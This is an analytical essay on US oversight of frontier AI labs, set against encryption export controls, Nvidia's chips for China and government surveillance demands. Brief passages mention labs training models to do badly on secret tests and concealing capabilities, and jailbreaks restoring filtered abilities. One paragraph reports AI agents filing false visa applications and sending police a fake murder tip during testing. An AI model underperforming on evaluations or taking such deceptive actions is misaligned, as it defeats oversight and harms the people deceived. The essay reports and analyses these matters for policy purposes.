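On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump posted the text on Truth Social, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Trump called these voluntary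 principles "morally binding".

Officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and announced dates for the work, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

| What each company agreed to | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from getting into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
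| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order, including biological and chemical threats. But the teams and auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a lab to tell the government or the public what it finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each company can choose its own evaluator, who has some reason to please the company.

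The outside auditor could still make under-testing harder. An auditor who examines a lab's controls every year might notice that the lab never tested for a particular capability, and employees who had warned about the gap could report it to the auditor.

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026), at its first official meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover biosecurity and control of models as well as cybersecurity. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027 and could replace much of the present arrangement.

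### Guessing at a secret threshold

A classified threshold is harder for labs to evade. If they knew the tests, they could train a model to do badly on them while keeping most of its hacking ability. Publishing the tests would also show foreign governments which attacks the United States fears most.

But keeping the threshold secret changes the choice for a lab that wants to stay below it. Suppose a lab can build a model with any hacking score up to 100, and each point is worth 1 to the company. Crossing the threshold reduces the model's value to the company by *C*, through delay and lost control over its customers. If the lab knows the threshold is 80, it will stop just short whenever *C* is more than 20, because the last 20 points would add less than *C*.

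Now suppose the lab knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 60 and 100, with every value equally likely. Each point above 60 still gains the lab 1, but it also adds a 1 in 40 chance of crossing, an average loss of *C*/40. The lab therefore stops at 60 if *C* is more than 40 and goes all the way to 100 if *C* is less than 40.

| Cost of crossing (*C*) | Score if the lab knows the threshold is 80 | Score if the threshold is secret |
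|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | Just under 80 | 100 |
| 50 | Just under 80 | 60 |

In this example, secrecy pushes labs to extremes. Those that find the review only moderately burdensome stop trying to avoid it, while those that find it very burdensome give up far more capability than the government wanted.

A lab can ask officials whether its model counts as covered. That reduces the guesswork, but the lab has to reveal what it is working on. A lab that asked about several versions in turn could locate the threshold quite closely, but officials would also learn a lot about how its models were improving.

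OpenAI's handling of Sol suggests that the leading labs are in the top row of the table. OpenAI advertised that Sol scored close to the model that had alarmed the government, presumably because customers would pay for a model that scored that well. The threshold is more likely to hold back a smaller company that has no Washington office and can't afford a month's delay.

### Is the scheme voluntary?

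Submitting models for testing is legally voluntary. Labs had been giving models to government testers since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls. Anthropic praised the June executive order, and OpenAI called for mandatory testing on the same day, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. So some labs would probably take part without any threat.

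The trouble is that a lab might expect refusal to make state control more likely. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that a lab would lose 10 under state control, and that refusing the review raises the chance of control from 10% to 30%. Refusal then adds 2 to the lab's expected loss, so the lab will join as long as it loses less than that from the review. Officials don't have to threaten anyone, because they showed in June what they could do and each lab can estimate the odds.

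Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls the reviews "nominally voluntary". That seems fair for any lab with a model near the top of the field, and both of the summer's requests fit this description. OpenAI accepted a process it disliked while its main competitor's best models were off the market. In September, according to the Greek version of Politico's report, labs had to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure.

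Companies have also put pressure on the government. Technology executives stopped the May draft in one night. A company with that kind of influence can negotiate over a government request, though Anthropic was in a weaker position to do so than most after its fight with the Pentagon.

### Does candour pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about their models before launching them that June. OpenAI held Sol back when officials asked and kept its preview running. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and objected when officials wanted it withdrawn, and the model was then unavailable for 18 days. Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced the day after the accord. It gave the government early access and released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *Gemini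 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that a wider release would have to wait until US agencies and the early partners had finished testing.

The three cases suggest that the government rewards labs that disclose a capability and then hold the model back. Disclosure alone did little to protect Anthropic. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when one of the labs had been fighting the Pentagon.

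The partner list gives labs the clearest reason to understate a capability, because a lab whose model is even slightly above the threshold has to choose its early customers with the government instead of on its own. Agencies that run their own tests would be hard to fool for long, but they can test only the models they receive, and the order leaves it to the lab to start the process.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic reported to the authorities that its AI agents had filed false visa applications with the State Department during testing and sent a fake murder tip to police in Philadelphia. The task force responded publicly that reporting such incidents is "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delays, but it named no penalties, according to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

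Officials had reason to be impatient with the labs. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that labs had often taken weeks or months to disclose cases of agents breaking into outside systems, and had sometimes disclosed them only after independent researchers found them. Hiding a break-in is riskier for a lab than hiding a test result, because the victim has its own records. At the November meeting CNA describes, the task force discussed how hospitals, banks and other operators of essential services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The published account mentions no such protection for labs, though it mentions work on standards for what they must report.

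Clayton has said he wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. He also oversees the intelligence agencies, and his vice chair is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has more reason than Google to consult its lawyers before speaking candidly with either man.

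## Have firms built weaker products to satisfy national security controls?

The disputes of 2026 are too recent to show whether frontier labs will train weaker models to avoid conflict with the government, because planning and training a model takes many months. Makers of encryption software and AI chips have faced a similar choice for much longer. The US government has restricted exports of encryption software and chips above a certain strength, and companies have designed products to fit the limits.

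### Forty-bit keys

Encryption software scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try keys until the message makes sense. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys.

In the early 1990s, US law classed encryption as a munition. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it. A 1992 agreement with software makers made mass-market programs much easier to export if their keys had only 40 bits. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee of the National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

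A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 an MIT student found one in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested 830,000 keys a second, so trying every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days. Trying every 128-bit key would take the same computer about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years.

Export controls kept Netscape, which made the leading web browser, from selling its 128-bit encryption abroad, so it sold a version with 40-bit encryption outside the United States. In July 1995 someone posted a message encrypted with the export version and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the key after eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Netscape replied that 40-bit encryption was still enough for ordinary credit-card purchases because such an attack was expensive. It also asked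 customers to lobby against the controls.

Netscape had built a browser with strong encryption, but most of its American users had the weak version. Foreigners could download anything Netscape put on the internet, so the downloadable browser had weak encryption, and Americans used it far more than the boxed version, which had strong encryption. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many wouldn't.

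Cost explains much of this. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version of a program cost fairly little, but marketing and supporting two versions was expensive, so many companies sold one exportable version to everybody. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government had no limits on encryption at home, so it tried to use the export rules to influence what Americans used.

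Some developers went further and removed encryption altogether. Officials mostly decided case by case whether to license exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits, and their reasons for refusing could be classified. One company told a National Research Council committee that it had stripped all cryptography from a product, including functions for checking users' identities, even though the rules allowed those functions. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for secure logins, cut out its encryption code. The committee thought small firms without legal staff were the most likely to leave encryption out.

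### Letting the government in

Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, was able to sell software with longer encryption keys abroad by giving the US government part of each key. Its Notes program used 64-bit keys in North America, and from January 1996 the international edition did too. But the international edition encrypted 24 of the bits so that only the US government could read them, and attached the result to the message. *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996), an announcement of the scheme, calls this attachment a "workfactor reduction field".

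American agents therefore had 40 bits left to guess, while everyone else had 64. The MIT student's computer would take 15 days to guess 40 bits and about 700,000 years to guess 64. Lotus had made the product stronger against criminals and foreign spies, but not against the US government. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

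The Clipper chip was a more ambitious version of the same bargain. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES, a standard 56-bit method. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed Clipper as a replacement, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy many of the devices. AT&T recalled the original model.

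The Clipper chip had a stronger cipher than DES, with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call, it also sent an encrypted copy of that call's key, which officials could unlock with another key split between two agencies. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had checked this extra field, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, found that a user could make up fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts. The two callers could then use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government a usable copy of the key.

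Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without this flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for thieves, and Clipper needed special hardware at a time when encryption software was becoming almost free. No other company made a full product based on it. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* says the government was the only major customer and that most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

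AT&T came closest to giving up a capability under pressure when it withdrew a product it had already announced. But it then made several other versions, including one with a different 56-bit cipher and an export model whose 40-bit cipher was reportedly weak even for its key length.

### The weak versions outlived the rules

The government relaxed the export rules around the end of the 1990s, but many web servers kept accepting the old export ciphers so that old browsers could still connect. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser contacts a server, the two first agree on a method of encryption. An attacker between them could interfere with this step and exploit a bug in the browser to make both sides use an export cipher, which the attacker could then break.

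On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of the secure web servers whose certificates browsers trusted were exposed to the attack, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). That share soon fell to 6.5% as operators changed their settings. Among all secure web servers, including those without trusted certificates, the exposed share fell from 26.3% to 11.8%.

Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack that exploited export limits on the method two computers use to agree on a key. The rules had capped the numbers in that calculation at 512 bits, and most of the exposed servers used one of two standard numbers. After a week of preparatory calculations for each number, the team could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam worked against 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. In 2016 *DROWN* described an attack through an obsolete protocol that also relied on export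 ciphers, and found 33% of secure web servers vulnerable.

These attacks affected Americans too, although the rules had never limited what they could use at home. The designers of the 40-bit compromise may have been right about who could break such keys in 1992, but computers got faster and the weak option stayed in place.

### Nvidia's chips for China

AI chips show how a company responds to a limit published in full. In October 2022 the US government required licences for chips sold to China that reached two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 exactly matched.

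A chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both computing power and connection speed. Nvidia slowed the connections, which weakened the chip less, and left the main computing power unchanged.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Computing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800, for China | 312 | 400 | 4,992 |
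| H100 | 989 | 900 | about 15,800 |
| H800, for China | 989 | 400 | about 15,800 |
| H20, for China | 148 | 900 | about 2,370 |

Slower connections matter because a lab divides a large training run among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. But engineers can work around some of the delay. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024 and assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing communication. It reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot, also trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 on H800s.

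In October 2023 the US government dropped the test for connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began for chips of its kind. This time Nvidia had to remove about 85% of the H100's computing power. It restored the fast connections, which the rule no longer counted, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. The H20 was therefore poor at training for its generation but quite good at running finished models, which depends heavily on memory.

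In April 2025 the government again adjusted its rule in response to what Nvidia had built, this time by requiring licences for the H20 too. That summer it agreed to grant them. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences.

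In January 2026 the government changed its approach and began considering licences for the H200, an improved H100 that Nvidia had not weakened for China. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

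This arrangement didn't last. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China, which wants its companies to use domestic chips, had not let them in.

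The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department had introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The rule requires sellers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries more than 12 million points of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to roughly 750 H100s. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

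At DeepSeek's reported efficiency, 750 such chips could repeat the V3 training run in about five months instead of two. The limit therefore mainly slows a run of that size, though training a frontier model today takes far more computing power than V3 did.

Nvidia has less reason than before to design another weaker chip for China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. If she is right, a chip designed for China would take up factory capacity that Nvidia could use for more profitable products.

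### Do labs stop training just below the line?

Some governments also set thresholds for AI models based on the total number of operations used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the resulting duties, which include notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports to the US government above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law that took effect in 2026 uses the same threshold.

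Meta's Llama 3 releases do not suggest that the company was avoiding the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In July 2024, after the EU had settled the text of its law, Meta released a 405-billion-parameter version trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version released three months earlier was a little below the threshold, at an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate uses a common method, which multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (the weights inside the model) and by the number of pieces of text in the training data, in this case about 15 trillion.

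Many other labs have crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had reached it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens more to do so within months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

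The effect of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is harder to judge because so few models were near it while Biden's order was in force. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collected estimates of 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.5. The first model above 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimates was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, although Elon Musk had announced the end of its main training run in early January, while the order still applied. Before California's law took effect, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

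These counts show that the leading labs did not treat either number as a ceiling, but they can't rule out that some smaller developers stopped just short. Economists detect this in other industries by looking for an unusual number of firms just under a legal size limit, but they know each firm's size fairly precisely. Outsiders must estimate training compute from either the hardware and time a developer used or the size of the model and its data. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, describes difficulties with both methods. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations might appear anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, and any cluster below the threshold would be hard to distinguish from the models above it.

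A cluster of models below a compute threshold wouldn't prove that developers were building weaker models, either. Developers can often achieve the same ability with less computation by using better data or more efficient methods. By the usual formula, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, yet it competed with models that had used much more. Good engineering and a shortage of chips explain that figure better than a wish to avoid European rules.

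Labs also have much less to lose by crossing a reporting threshold than Nvidia had by crossing an export threshold. A lab that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must do more testing and reporting but can still sell the model, while Nvidia would have lost most of its Chinese sales.

### Keeping the strong version for some customers

Netscape and Lotus kept selling strong encryption to Americans, and Nvidia kept developing faster chips for the rest of the world while making slower ones for China. For these firms, the controls limited who could buy the best product but had no visible effect on whether it was made. The exceptions were the firms that dropped encryption and the makers of Kerberos copies without it. Most of them had little money or were unsure of the rules.

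How much companies weakened their products seems to have depended heavily on how predictable the rules were. The National Research Council observed that when rules are clear, companies tend to go "right up to the line" and look for ways around it. Nvidia did this twice. Vague rules made encryption companies overcautious, and some removed features the government would have allowed. The classified threshold for AI models could make developers overcautious too.

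Labs already sell different versions of one model to different customers, and Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by adding a filter rather than retraining the model. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can create a second version much more cheaply than a 1990s software company could support a second product, so the lab should be less likely to give every customer the weaker version.

Controls based on nationality will keep affecting domestic users until labs can check their customers' nationality. Netscape put weak encryption in its downloadable browser because it could not keep foreigners from downloading it. Anthropic had the same problem in June 2026, when it switched off two models for everyone.

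Frontier models also cost far more to develop than an encryption feature, so losing a market matters more. For example, a model might cost 4 to train and bring in 3 at home and 3 abroad. If the state allows only a reduced version abroad, worth 2, the lab still earns 5 and trains the model. If the state allows no foreign sales, the lab earns 3 and doesn't train it. Selling a reduced version abroad can therefore make the strong one worth building, and a government that banned foreign sales of both could end up with neither.

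Weakening an AI model is a less reliable control than weakening a chip. The buyer of an H20 can't restore the missing computing power, but someone with a jailbreak may recover an ability that a filter was supposed to block. Officials who accepted the H20 might therefore reasonably refuse a filtered model. To satisfy them, a lab might have to remove the ability during training, which is harder and could also weaken the version it sells at home.

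The encryption and chip cases offer little evidence about whether firms would conceal a product's strength, because the strength of encryption and chips is easy to measure. Anyone could learn the length of Netscape's keys, and Nvidia's customers needed to know the speed of its chips. A frontier lab can under-test a model or conceal its capabilities in ways that Netscape and Nvidia could not with their products.

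Models that a lab hosts itself are also unlikely to stay weakened for as long as the export ciphers stayed in use, because the lab can remove a filter for every customer in one update. It can't update other people's copies of a model whose weights it has published, so if it weakened such a model to satisfy a rule, people could still be running that version years after the rule ended.

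## How have technology firms responded to surveillance demands and secrecy orders?

Governments can order a company to hand over customer data, and they often forbid it to disclose the order. Some technology firms have complied quietly, some have gone to court, and others have redesigned a product so that they had nothing to hand over, or stopped offering it. AI labs now get similar demands because they store their users' conversations.

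### Yahoo's secret court case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government order American companies, without a warrant for each person, to hand over the communications of people it believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused its first orders, and the dispute went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Yahoo argued that the programme was too broad and violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court disagreed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*.

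Yahoo appealed, and the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, until it complied. The total would have reached about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo complied in May 2008 and lost its appeal in August.

ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that officials then got the court's permission to show other technology companies documents from the case to persuade them to comply. Yahoo's competitors therefore learned about its defeat while its customers didn't know about the case. The appeal court left Yahoo's name out of the censored ruling it published in January 2009.

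The public learned of the programme, called PRISM, in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The Intercept (2014) lists Google, YouTube, AOL and Skype among the companies that supplied data. The leaked slides also named Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and the chat service Paltalk. Several of the companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers and said they only obeyed legal orders. Because the orders were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had fought them or agreed at once.

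In 2014 Yahoo got about 1,500 pages of the record released. Its general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote in a post that other parts were still classified and "unknown even to our team" (quoted in Common Dreams, *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data*, 2014).

Yahoo seems to have resisted less the next time. Reuters reported in 2016 that the company had secretly built a program the year before to scan all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. According to the report, Yahoo's security team didn't know about the program and thought hackers had installed it when they found it. Yahoo called the report misleading.

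### Lavabit closes and Apple refuses

Lavabit was an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In June 2013 the FBI got a court order for data about the messages of one customer, later identified as Snowden. When Levison resisted, the FBI obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private encryption keys, which would have exposed every customer's traffic. He handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy.

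Levison complied after two days and shut Lavabit down on 8 August, telling customers that he couldn't legally explain why. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 but didn't decide whether officials may demand such keys, because Levison hadn't properly raised that objection earlier. Silent Circle closed its encrypted email service within a day of Lavabit's shutdown, before anyone had asked it for data.

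Larger companies changed their products instead. In September 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that it could no longer extract their contents for the police. By 2016 WhatsApp had given all its users end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase itself after ten wrong passcodes, and Apple was to write software that removed this limit. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple had already given the FBI its backups of the phone, but it publicly refused to write the software, which it estimated would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It argued that the same tool would endanger other people's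 phones.

The day before the hearing, the government said that someone else might be able to unlock the phone. A week later the FBI had unlocked it and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order. Unlike Yahoo and Lavabit, Apple could ask customers and other companies for support during the case, because the order was public.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection extends encryption to backups in iCloud, its online storage service. According to The Record, the keys stay on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even if it receives a lawful request.

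In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read encrypted data that users store in iCloud. The order was a technical capability notice, which under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a company to change its service so that the state can use its surveillance powers. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that recipients may not reveal receiving one. The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. Later that month Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, and gave existing users time to turn it off.

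Apple avoided building a way into encrypted data for the British government, which wanted access to users' data worldwide, by withdrawing its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups from Britain. But ordinary iCloud backups use keys that Apple holds, so the withdrawal left British users' backups open to lawful requests and gave the government much of what it wanted at home.

Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, according to 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025), a notice from the chambers of Apple's barristers. In its judgment, the tribunal described extensive press coverage of the order, which had left little to keep secret.

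American officials also objected to the order. On 19 August 2025 they announced that Britain had agreed to drop it, but a court filing ten days later still described access to iCloud customers worldwide (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Britain then issued a second order (Computer Weekly, *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*), and the tribunal dismissed Apple's case about the first. On 4 August 2026 the campaign group Liberty (2026) announced that Apple had brought a second complaint. The demand had not ended after eighteen months, despite Apple's protest, a leak and American objections.

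### Secrecy that the state imposes

Gag orders are common in ordinary investigations as well. Microsoft sued the US government in 2016, saying it had received nearly 2,600 of them in 18 months and that about two-thirds had no end date. It dropped the suit the next year, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to set time limits.

American companies can publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a wide range. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* uses a narrower range, 0 to 99, but the company has to wait a year to publish it, so its latest figure is for 2024. The public therefore can't tell whether either lab received a handful of demands or dozens.

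Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office lets defence agencies read sensitive patent applications. If an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Orders can cover inventions that the government neither owns nor paid for, although most cover work that it supported. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely.

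The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 5,784 at the end of fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), to 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a newer total of 6,543. Few orders affect private inventors with no government connection, who received 39 new ones in fiscal 2017 and, according to the video, 18 in fiscal 2025.

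An inventor can avoid the risk of a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. A lab that feared an order could keep a new training method as a trade secret, and then neither the agencies nor the public would read about it.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after six months, when a newspaper published similar information. The courts never finally decided whether the rule is constitutional.

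The rule matters to AI labs because a model's correct answer about bomb design could be classified. Anthropic leaves testing its models for nuclear risks to the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 confirmed the tests but gave no results. There is good reason to withhold them, since detailed results might help someone build a weapon, but the public then has to trust that the safeguards are adequate without knowing what the government learned about how dangerous a model is in this area.

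In the early 1980s, cryptographers accepted voluntary review of their papers by the NSA, which worried that university research would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, and researchers could refuse. Many papers appeared unchanged after the NSA had seen them.

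The scheme was less voluntary for a company that depended on government work. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox, a large federal contractor, not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. One of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. Labs that take part in the voluntary review of AI models are in a similar position if they want federal contracts, but nobody can leak a closed model's abilities by sharing a paper.

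### Warrants for chatbot conversations

Police can get a warrant for a chatbot conversation much as they would for an email. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* says the company answers government requests only if they come with valid legal process or if it believes an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. The table shows the requests that two labs have reported, excluding national security demands.

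| Requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2024 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| For other account information | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

OpenAI received about 11 times as many government requests for user content in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024, though the numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic hands over data every time. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests, and Anthropic did so for 7 of the 20 requests it received for account information.

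Counts of government requests leave out reports a lab makes on its own initiative. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for such material, more than 800 for every government request for a user's conversations. Most of what the authorities learn about users from OpenAI may therefore come from the company's own monitoring.

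### Who has to help under Section 702

The law that Yahoo fought was a forerunner of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to PBS. Under Section 702, the FISA court approves the government's general procedures each year, and intelligence agencies then choose foreign targets abroad without individual warrants. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, up from almost 292,000 the year before, according to Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026).

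Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already covered companies that store or process data for the public, which probably included chatbot providers. In April 2024 Congress extended it to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as hotels and restaurants. Supporters particularly wanted it to cover data centres. Most labs rent computing power from other companies, so officials might now be able to approach a lab's landlord or cloud provider instead of the lab. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance did not protect its customers from Section 702 orders.

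The main objection to Section 702 is that the government can also collect the messages of Americans who email a foreign target. Chatbot logs should raise this problem less often, because a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person. But that person may tell the chatbot things they would never put in an email, or paste in other people's messages.

Before Section 702 expired in June 2026, some telecoms carriers warned that they might stop collecting data because they could be sued for continuing without a law authorizing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). But the FISA court's existing approvals outlast the law, and companies that refuse to comply still risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Elizabeth Goitein, a privacy advocate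 quoted in the WBAA article, expected the court to reject any challenge quickly.

Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters were considering in November whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. They wanted to act before January because the new Congress is more likely to demand warrants for searches of Americans' data.

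### Tumbler Ridge and reporting users to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report her to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

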